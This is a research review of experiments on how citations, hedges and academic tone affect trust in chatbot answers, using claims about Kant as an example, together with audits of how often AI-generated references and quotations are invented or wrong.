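Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. But every highlighted answer had either both green (high confidence) and orange (low confidence) or orange alone, so green was never tested by itself. Orange-only answers scored 0.338 points lower than those with both colours. If people saw the orange-only version about three times in seven, as often as the reference group saw bad links, then highlighting in both colours lowered trust by only about 0.01 points, and nearly all of the drop came from the orange-only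 answers. The wording of the answers stayed the same, so this isn't evidence about the effect of hedged wording.

### Answers that were wrong

Neither experiment was designed to vary whether the answers were true, so they provide only limited evidence about whether citations raise trust regardless of accuracy. In the trust model, citations add b to trust in a false claim and b + d to trust in a true one. If a proportion p of the answers are true, averaging over all the answers gives an effect of b + pd.

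Suppose 90% of the answers GPT-4 gave Ding and colleagues' participants were right. The rise in trust of about 0.39 could then mean that citations raised trust equally in true and false answers (b = 0.39, d = 0), or that they raised it only in true ones (b = 0, d ≈ 0.44). The data fit both possibilities, but in the first, citations would make someone reading a false claim about Kant trust it more, and in the second they would not.

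Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, did vary accuracy. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering the plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight, and the wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting dose.

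Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw icons for its sources, either alone or with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The rest saw the answer with a confidence rating but no sources, and the rating was shown as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage. All participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and said how much they would trust the chatbot.

People were bad at spotting wrong answers, with or without help. On a scale where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 meant "mostly accurate", they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. A high-confidence rating instead of a low one raised perceived accuracy about as much (from 3.62 to 3.77) as the answer being correct.

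Answers with source icons alone averaged 3.79, which was not significantly higher than in any other group, including the one that saw no indicator. Trust was higher with source icons than with confidence percentages, but not significantly higher than with no indicator.

This result doesn't contradict the two earlier experiments. Judging from the printed statistics, only about 520 people saw source icons alone and about 520 saw no indicator, so the 95% interval for the difference between the groups extends about 0.12 standard deviations either way. Warren and colleagues could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found for references, about 0.08 standard deviations. They would have had a fair chance of detecting one as large as Ding and colleagues' estimate for valid citations, about 0.17.

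The more important question is whether source icons raised trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones. Warren and colleagues had the data to estimate this, and they seem to have fitted the necessary model. Their analysis has 5,115 degrees of freedom, exactly the number left after using 5,151 participants to estimate a separate average for each of the 36 combinations of indicator, topic and correctness. But for this analysis they report only the overall effects of those three factors, not whether the indicator's effect depended on correctness.

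A second analysis found no significant interactions for perceived accuracy, but it can't show the effect of sources by themselves. It includes only participants who saw some expression of confidence, leaving out both those who saw source icons alone and those who saw no indicator.

Reporting the missing interaction would help, but it wouldn't settle the question. With about 260 people for each combination of sources and correctness, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.35 standard deviations, which is twice the largest overall effect of citations in these experiments. To have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 0.08, it would need about 4,900 people per combination, or 19,600 in total.

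After the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. The effect of correctness on trust rose from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations. The differences between source indicators were no longer significant, so the icons didn't preserve trust in a chatbot once people knew it had made a mistake.

### How often people check

In all three experiments, people judged the citations mostly by their appearance. Warren and colleagues' participants saw only screenshots, so they couldn't click on the citations to check them. Participants in the other two experiments could check, so it matters how many did.

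Ding and colleagues' figure of 9.77% is the best available, but it is based on mouse movements. It includes times when the pointer passed over a citation number by accident, and it doesn't show whether anyone opened or read the cited page. Participants with five citations were much more likely to check at least one (59 of 101 people, against 24 of 96 with a single citation). This could be because they were more curious or because the pointer was more likely to pass over one of five numbers. Across both groups, 42% of people checked at least once during their ten questions.

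People who checked the citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign of distrust, on the theory that we monitor people less when we trust them. Disappointment with the source could produce the same correlation, but the researchers found no significant loss of trust after people looked at a random citation.

Li and Aral counted clicks on each page but didn't separate clicks on references from other clicks. People shown references made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who weren't, and spent about six seconds longer on each answer. Even if every extra click went to a reference, that is only about one click for every three answers. Participants put the most effort into the first answer they saw, but those whose first answer contained a bad link didn't trust it significantly less (−0.028, standard error 0.089).

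People say they are more careful than this. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, and 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, with reviewing the chatbot's sources among the most common methods. Both sets of figures can be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time. But these self-reports are a poor guide to whether people will check any particular citation.

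Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, and some of their remarks suggest that a citation might raise trust without being opened, because readers take it as evidence of effort. One said that a link makes it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research". Another said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study of chatbot answers on practical matters such as train times, even people whose task was to evaluate the answers sometimes gave good scores to ones with mediocre references.

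Citations can improve people's judgement when checking takes little effort. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that makes claims about a dataset, with citations that open a small window showing the steps of the analysis and their results. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had these citations than when they had no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. In the terms of the trust model, b was negative and b + d was positive, which is what a good citation should achieve. (Kim and colleagues also found less overreliance with sources, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).)

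This result seems to conflict with the finding that bad citations raise trust as much as good ones, but the citations were very different. Readers have to look up a bracketed number before they can judge the evidence, while the window showed the evidence next to the claim. The result also comes from claims that readers can verify by following a calculation, and very few claims about Kant can be checked that way.

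### From web answers to claims about Kant

The effect is plausibly larger for claims about historical thinkers. Ding and colleagues' participants chose their own questions, so they may have known something about many of the subjects, and Li and Aral asked about political issues on which many Americans already have opinions. But most people don't know what Kant wrote in 1797, so they may give more weight to whether an answer has a reference.

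Li and Aral provide a little indirect evidence for this. References raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who didn't work in technology. Perhaps these participants were less sure of their own judgement of the answers. But the experiment didn't measure what participants knew about the nine topics, and people with and without degrees differ in many other ways.

The effect may also depend on the kind of claim. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that, of the explanations they tested, naming sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. For subjective questions, participants largely ignored the sources. If that holds for philosophy, a citation should raise trust more in the claim that Kant called truthfulness an unconditional duty in 1797 than in a claim about what he would think of undercover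 policing.

That would be reassuring, because the second claim is the one a citation can't establish. But it depends on readers noticing that the question is open to dispute. "Kant would have opposed undercover policing" is phrased as a factual statement, and if readers take it as one, a citation may raise their trust as much as it would for a fact. Nobody seems to have tested how readers classify such claims, but Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to fact-based questions 0.374 points more, nearly as much as valid citations added.

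Bad citations to philosophy are also harder to catch than the ones in these experiments. Readers can spot a random web page from its address and a broken link by clicking on it. But if an answer cited Kant's essay on lying for a claim about undercover policing, the source would look relevant and the link would work. People looked at even the web address for only one answer in ten, so very few will read an eighteenth-century essay closely enough to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

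For the same reason, the experiments may understate how easily an irrelevant citation can pass a quick check. They provide even less evidence about the effect of an impressive citation, because none of them compared a bracketed number with a full reference to a famous work, with page numbers from a scholarly edition. *Search Arena* (2025) provides the closest evidence on citations that look relevant. Users' preference for an answer rose almost as much with irrelevant citations as with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), though preference isn't the same as trust.

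Warren and colleagues found that source icons stopped mattering once people knew whether the answer was right. This encouraging result applies less well to claims about thinkers than to practical advice. Someone who follows bad advice about a snake plant will eventually see the plant die. False claims about the documented record are sometimes corrected too, as when a teacher catches a student misquoting Kant. But extrapolations from that record are rarely corrected, so any trust the citation added may remain.

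## Do hedges and an academic tone raise trust or lower it?

Hedges in AI answers tend to lower trust, though sometimes only in the hedged claim and not in the system. An academic tone may raise it. In related experiments, longer or more technical explanations impressed readers without being any better, but nobody seems to have compared the same AI answer in plain and academic prose. Scholarly answers usually combine hedges with an academic tone, so the two effects could partly cancel out. None of the experiments below used claims about historical thinkers.

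### Belief in the claim and trust in the system

Someone who reads that Kant "would arguably have opposed undercover policing" may become less sure of the claim but think better of the chatbot for admitting doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured both reactions in an experiment with 404 Americans. It used real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing to eight yes-or-no medical questions, four of them answered wrongly. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw half the answers begin with a hedge, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. A fourth group had no AI, and everyone could search the internet.

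| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Correct answers overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

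First-person hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers, at no cost to their acceptance of right ones. They did not eliminate overreliance. People without the AI gave the same wrong answers 35.3% of the time, so seeing the AI's answers added about 32 points without hedges and 17 points with first-person hedges. (The split by right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less secure than the overall results.)

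First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, but not their ratings of its competence and honesty (3.86 with hedges, 3.90 without). Impersonal hedges did not significantly lower either measure. Apparently, people could doubt an answer without thinking less of the system that gave it.

The evidence that first-person hedges affect people differently from impersonal ones is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges significantly changed agreement and accuracy and impersonal ones did not, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. They did differ in willingness to use the system. This may be partly because 20.7% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

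Academic prose favours impersonal hedges, so hedging may do little to lower trust in a scholarly answer about Kant, but it may also do little to warn readers. Kim and colleagues put a whole clause of doubt at the start of the answer, in place of "Yes" or "No", while "arguably" is one word in the middle of a sentence and easy to miss.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) distinguishes "I am uncertain", which suits a gap in the model's knowledge, from "It is uncertain", which suits a question that the evidence leaves open. A chatbot should use "I am uncertain" when it doesn't know whether Kant wrote a sentence, and "It is uncertain" for the dispute over whether his essay on lying fits the rest of his ethics. If it says "it is unclear whether Kant wrote this" when the text is easy to look up, it presents a gap in its own knowledge as a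 scholarly dispute.

### Why hedges at random helped

Hedges placed at random improved accuracy, probably because they prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Searching tends to confirm right answers and expose wrong ones, so a hedge can help even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

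Hedges helped much less when people had no way to check the AI's answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which one player tells an AI which piece to place. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message whether it had picked the right piece. The AI had picked correctly only about 36% of the time.

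The three most relevant groups all read a precise description of the chosen piece. The first group saw no hedges. For the second, the researchers attached hedges to about half of the AI's mistakes and to none of its correct choices. For the third, they attached the same hedges wherever the AI's own reported uncertainty was high. That uncertainty was a poor guide to mistakes, since 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

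| | No hedges | Hedges on actual mistakes | Hedges from the AI's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct moves | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% |
| Accepted wrong moves | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% |
| Difference | 21.5 points | 37.3 points | 10.0 points |

Hedges placed on actual mistakes helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty made people less likely to accept either kind of move. They may also have made people worse at telling the two apart, but that drop was not statistically significant.

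Poelitz and colleagues cite the medical experiment as showing that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy. That fits the results within the group that saw first-person hedges, where accuracy was 75.7% with hedged answers and 73.6% with unhedged ones. But that group as a whole was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no hedges, perhaps because doubt about some answers made people more careful with the rest.

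Together, the two experiments suggest that a hedge is useful if the claim is wrong or if the reader can check it. A hedge on a claim about what Kant wrote in 1797 could therefore help even if the chatbot hedges carelessly, because the reader can look up the essay. But a reader can't look up an extrapolation, such as what Kant would have thought of undercover policing, and so depends on the chatbot to hedge the right claims.

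### Hedges in science reporting

Research on human writers gives more reason to think that hedges raise trust in the speaker. In *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (2008), Jakob Jensen had people read news reports that either included or left out a study's limitations. Readers found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the report included limitations voiced by the scientists who had done the research.

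Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found no such gain in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, they added statements of uncertainty to figures in the news, such as unemployment statistics. People noticed the uncertainty, and their trust in the number and its source fell slightly. Trust fell mostly in response to verbal statements that the number might be higher or lower, while numerical ranges lowered it very little.

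The two results conflict less than they seem to. The scientists in Jensen's study volunteered the weaknesses of their own work, which readers could take as a sign of honesty. A vague remark that a statistic might be wrong doesn't show the same candour or give readers anything they can use. Jensen also asked about trust in the people behind the claim, whereas van der Bles and colleagues asked about trust in both the people and the number. It is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain.

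If this explanation is right, the content of a hedge matters more than its presence. "Kant's remarks on spies concern war, so they may not apply to the police" gives a specific limitation, as Jensen's scientists did. "Kant would arguably have opposed it" is closer to the vague remark. But readers may not give a chatbot the same credit they give scientists, who risk some of their reputation by admitting a weakness. Some participants in the medical experiment thought the AI hedged to avoid liability or to appear thoughtful.

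### How well an AI's hedges match its confidence

Readers can only use hedges to sort claims if the model hedges more when it is less sure, and preferably when it is more likely to be wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for the first of these. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question again several times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it:

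confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

If a model wrote that Kant "probably" changed his mind about lying, and 4 of 20 new answers contradicted this, its confidence in that claim would be 0.8. Averaging over every sentence with "probably" gives the model's average confidence when it uses the word.

These levels carried over poorly from one subject to another. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting confidence from the hedge was 0.11 on new questions of the same kind, but 0.26 on questions from a different set. The models seemed to rank hedges fairly consistently from weak to strong, but much of that consistency came from including unhedged sentences in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So a reader can learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it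 uses "probably" or "possibly".

This measure of confidence also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that repeated the same false story about Kant every time would score 1. For extrapolations, agreement among a model's answers shows only that the model tends to answer that way.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedging with accuracy. They converted each answer's wording into a confidence score, based on how people interpret such wording, and calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random hedging would score 0.5, and a model whose right answers always sounded more confident than its wrong ones would score 1. The table gives results on three sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure.

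| Model | Instruction to hedge? | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Without the instruction, most scores were close to chance, so the models' default hedges were of little use for spotting errors. The instruction raised every score, which suggests that the models had some information about their own reliability that their default answers didn't express.

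Chatbots also seem to have trouble putting uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and asked them to pick a description from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually made the same choice when given the same numbers, but their choices did not reliably follow the size of the probability. They did even worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was, and supplying the summary statistics didn't solve the problem. A chatbot might therefore estimate accurately how divided Kant scholars are and still choose the wrong word for it.

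### Confident wording and missing steps

The wording of an answer can also affect how closely people examine its reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral situation, as a picture with a short description. An AI judged the situation and explained its judgement step by step. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers separately varied the tone by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps", or "clearly" and "definitely".

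| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people significantly less likely to report an error, but tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. An experiment that measured only trust would have missed the effect on error reporting. Warren and colleagues' high-confidence ratings also had a modest effect on perceived accuracy.

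Park and colleagues interpret the drop as weaker detection of flaws, but it may partly reflect a general reluctance to complain. The three percentages average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of explanation, including the sound ones (48%), and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). The percentages therefore seem to include false alarms about sound explanations as well as correctly identified flaws. If confident wording reduced both equally, people wouldn't have become worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

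This experiment's results on missing steps are the most relevant to claims about thinkers. People noticed 69% of contradictions but only 39% of omissions, and confident wording seemed to reduce error reports most when a step was missing. An argument that goes straight from Kant's essay on lying to a verdict on undercover policing also leaves out a step, the reason for treating the two cases alike. Academic hedges might draw some attention to the gap, but the difference between hedged and neutral wording was small (50.4% against 47.0%).

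Trust depended much more on whether people liked the verdict. When the reasoning was sound, average trust was 4.45 if the verdict matched the benchmark's answer and 1.97 if it didn't. Trust and agreement correlated at 0.82. Readers may likewise trust a chatbot's account of Kant because they share the opinion it attributes to him, and a few hedges could have little effect by comparison.

### Academic tone

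Academic prose also tends to be longer and more technical. The evidence on length is the most direct, because it comes from AI answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between estimated and actual accuracy.

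The best-known experiment on technical vocabulary predates chatbots. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, and the effect was strongest for bad explanations. Students taking a neuroscience course were impressed too, but experts were not. In the trust model, irrelevant neuroscience had a positive b and a negative d, because it helped bad explanations more than good ones. This is worse than raising trust equally for all explanations, since it narrows the gap between how satisfying people find good and bad ones.

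Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues replicated the basic effect in *Superfluous neuroscience information makes explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing* (2015), but found it for both good and bad explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience was also more persuasive than irrelevant material from social science or from prestigious natural sciences such as physics. If technical language were impressive in itself, the other fields should have worked about as well. Perhaps people think of the brain as the real cause of behaviour, so mentioning it makes an explanation seem deeper.

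This makes it risky to assume that philosophical jargon has the same effect. "Kant's deontological rigorism precludes covert deception" sounds more learned than "Kant thought lying was always wrong, so he would be against it", but some readers may just find it harder to follow. A mention of the categorical imperative might persuade readers as neuroscience does, by seeming to give the underlying reason for Kant's verdict. An experimenter could test this by adding a true but irrelevant sentence about the categorical imperative to good and bad arguments about Kant.

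No study appears to have directly tested how an academic tone affects trust in AI answers. Herbold and colleagues' generated responses were more formal than the real ones and seemed more authentic, but they differed in too many other ways to show that formality was the reason. The lack of a test is surprising, because tone is fairly easy to vary by itself. For now, the claim that academic tone raises trust in an AI's account of a thinker is a reasonable guess based on evidence about length and neuroscience.

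### Do hedges make the other sentences look verified?

A hedge might raise belief in the claims around it, even if it lowers belief in the claim it qualifies. Suppose a chatbot writes that Kant condemned all lies, that he would arguably have opposed undercover policing, and that his main concern was public trust in the state. A reader who notices "arguably" may conclude that the chatbot marks its guesses, and so take the unhedged remark about public trust as established, even though it is a contestable interpretation.

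Warning labels on news can have a similar effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would. Readers seem to have assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check. When the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, presumably because a missing label no longer suggested that anyone had checked the headline.

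When a careful author states something without a hedge, readers can reasonably infer that the author has verified it. Suppose 80% of the sentences in an answer are true, and a scholar hedges 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Unhedged true sentences then make up 72% of the answer and unhedged false ones 8%, so 90% of the unhedged sentences are true.

A language model's hedges may not justify the same confidence. If an answer either has a hedge or doesn't, the score that Tao and colleagues used works out as

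score = (1 + h − f) / 2

where h is the share of false claims with a hedge and f is the share of true ones. The scholar's score is 0.75. GPT-5-mini scored 0.57 on PopQA without special instructions, so if it also hedged 10% of true claims, it would hedge only 24% of false ones. About 83% of its unhedged claims would then be true, barely more than the 80% for all claims. A reader who took its hedges for a scholar's would overestimate the unhedged claims by about 7 points.

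Nobody seems to have set out to test whether hedging some AI answers makes readers assume the unhedged ones have been verified. The two experiments on hedged AI answers allow a rough check, because each had a group that saw no hedges. If readers do make this assumption, they should accept unhedged wrong answers more often when some other answers are hedged than when none are.

| Experiment and type of hedge | Wrong answers accepted when no answers had hedges | Unhedged wrong answers accepted when others had hedges |
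|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, first-person | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Medical questions, impersonal | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Puzzle, hedges on actual mistakes | 51% | 37% |
| Puzzle, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 56% | 62% |

Only the last row shows a noticeable rise, and it was not statistically significant. In two of the other rows, people accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers, perhaps because the hedges made them doubt everything the AI said. Li and Aral's coloured highlighting also lowered trust on average. The differences in the other rows may also be due to chance, but the table gives little support to the idea that hedges work like warning labels.

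The difference may depend on who expresses the doubt. A warning label comes from a third party that appears to be checking headlines, so its absence suggests approval, whereas a speaker who keeps hedging may seem less reliable in general. This would fit the medical experiment, where the hedges that spread doubt to other answers were the first-person ones, which more people blamed on the AI itself.

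In both experiments, however, the hedges covered whole answers or messages, never just one sentence among several. Scholarly prose constantly mixes hedged and unhedged sentences, often within a paragraph, and readers would be most likely to take a missing hedge as a sign that the author had checked a claim when they see such a mix. To test this conjecture, an experimenter could put the same false, unhedged sentence about Kant into two versions of an answer, hedge the surrounding sentences in only one version, and compare how many people believe the false sentence in each.

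## How often are an AI's references and quotations wrong?

The error rate depends on the kind of error and on whether the AI searched the web. In two audits, models answering mostly from memory invented or garbled between 11% and 95% of their references. When models search the web, they rarely invent links, but in the largest audit about three in ten of their citations misrepresented the source. Two leading models asked to identify the author of a quotation from memory were right about a quarter of the time. None of these tests focused on philosophy or history, and audits in those fields appear to be scarce, so the rates for claims about thinkers such as Kant could be quite different.

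A citation can go wrong in four ways, and some are much harder to catch than others.

| Fault | Invented example | How a reader could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | An article on Kant and policing that nobody wrote | Search for the article |
| Real source wrongly described | Varden's entry on Kant's essay, credited to Timmermann | Compare the details with the published version |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Kant's 1797 essay, cited for a verdict on undercover policing | Read the essay |
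| False or misattributed quotation | A sentence by Constant, quoted as Kant's | Search Kant's works for the sentence |

A citation is invalid if its source is invented or misdescribed. A false quotation is also an inaccurate claim about the documented record, because to quote a sentence as Kant's, for example, is to claim that he wrote it.

### Invented and misdescribed sources

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models by asking them for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and did not allow an empty reply. The researchers looked up 331,809 titles in bibliographic databases and on the web. They counted a reference as invalid if the closest title was less than about 90% similar, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. By that rule, 50.3% of the references were invalid. The table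 shows six of the models.

| Model | Invalid without search | Invalid with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 95.3% | 94.6% |

Surprisingly, search didn't help. But Xu and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning along with search, and they reached the models through an outside service that may not provide each company's full search system. Their comparison is therefore a poor guide to how chatbots with search perform in ordinary use. All 13 models also date from 2025 or earlier.

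Requiring a fixed number of references probably raised the rates, since a model that can correctly cite only six relevant papers has to invent four to fill a list of ten. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four fields of science and engineering, without relying on search, and found lower rates, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini gave only about half as many references as most of the other models, so its rate may be low partly because it stopped when it had no more real papers to cite. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

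Neither audit gives a separate rate for real sources that the model described wrongly. Xu and colleagues accepted any reference with the right title, even if the author or year was wrong. Naser scored each reference on its title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 points out of 100 as hallucinated. But in a check of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real, so some of Naser's "hallucinated" references are real works with garbled details, and the true rates of invention are somewhat lower than Naser's figures.

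The best evidence on misdescribed sources comes from published papers. Xu and colleagues ran the references in 56,381 computer science papers through their software and checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found 603 references to works they could not trace and 136 that gave wrong details for real works. One of the 136 had the right authors and conference but a very different title. It appeared in a 2021 paper, before ChatGPT, so people make this mistake without AI too.

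Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real may not help. Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the average accuracy was 38%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the low score may partly reflect replies the researchers couldn't use.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. They retrieved as many of the cited pages as they could and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well each citing sentence matched its page, from 1 to 5. They counted scores of 1 or 2 as failures.

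Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of 761,495 citations failed, most of them because the cited page didn't contain the claim at all. They describe their rates as lower bounds because many of the pages they couldn't retrieve were forum posts. That is a good reason to think they underestimated how often models cite weak sources, but not how often models misreport what their sources say.

They also judged whether each source was suitable for its subject. A personal blog, for example, might be suitable for a cooking question but not a medical one. 27.1% of citations failed this test, and the models that reported their sources more faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. Claude Haiku misreported only 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were unsuitable, while GPT-5 misreported 42.3% and only 8.0% were unsuitable. On a question about Kant, a model that reports its sources faithfully might repeat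 a blogger's mistake, while one that chooses better sources might cite a university's page for a claim that isn't on it.

A claim can be true even if its citation is bad. All ten models reached the same conclusion when asked about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of those citations failed. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed.

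In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted claims instead of citations. They analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models decided when to search the web. Language models then split the answers into single claims and judged whether the pages supported each one.

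Depending on the system, only 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citation directly after them. Pages cited elsewhere in the answer supported some of the other claims. Between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages the AI had found but not cited, and 15% to 20% or more had no support in any page it found. Only about 1% to 2% of links led to a missing page with no archived copy, which Amani and colleagues took as a sign that the page had never existed.

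These figures can't be compared directly with Seo and colleagues' 30.6%, which looks much better, because the two studies divide by different totals. Suppose an answer about Kant contains ten claims, five of them with citations, and four of those citations support their claims. Amani and colleagues would report that citations support 40% of the claims, while Seo and colleagues would report that 20% of the citations fail. The first figure is more useful to someone who assumes that the references cover the whole answer, and the second to someone deciding whether to trust a particular footnote.

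### False and misattributed quotations

In the closest test of whether AI attributes quotations correctly, *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Berman, Chang and colleagues asked 11 models, without search, who wrote thousands of quotations between 5 and 30 words long. On the main set of 7,964 quotations, GPT-5.1 named the right author 26.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. GPT-5.1 named nobody for about 13%, so it must have named the wrong author for about 60%. Several other models were right less than 10% of the time.

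The errors came from missing knowledge. When Berman and colleagues included the quotation and its author in the prompt, alongside four similar quotations, the models were almost always right.

Accuracy would probably be higher for Kant, since it rose with an author's fame. Most authors in the study were much less famous than Kant because the researchers, who were studying bias, balanced them by race and gender and matched them for fame. But fame could also cause errors, if a model attributes someone else's remark about duty to Kant because it sounds like him.

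The test also ran in the opposite direction from most questions about thinkers, in which a student names Kant, for example, and asks for his words. A better test would ask models for quotations from named thinkers and then check them against the collected works. *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature* (2024) reports that an AI system asked to find passages in a literary text made up quotations, even though its instructions said that they must be exact. This is a single old example with no error rate.

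Current models can quote very accurately in some conditions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check, compared with 98.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 69.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores near 100% suggest that the models were copying from a supplied text, which is easier than quoting from memory.

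### Would the rates be similar for philosophy?

Rates from computer science may not transfer to philosophy, since they vary widely even within computer science. Across the 13 models Xu and colleagues tested, an average of 29% of references were invalid in research on language processing and 80% in research on digital libraries.

Kant should be one of the easier subjects, because models are better at recalling old and famous works. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Naser also reports that every model invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work. (The printed rates of 74.1% and 55.0% can't be right for the whole dataset, since the overall rate in the table of models works out at 41.7%.)

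Chatbots also seem to invent fewer references on familiar topics. Naser cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, compared with 28% to 29% on less well-known disorders. By analogy, a chatbot should invent fewer references about Kant than about Marsilius of Padua, and fewer references to Kant's own books than to last year's articles about them.

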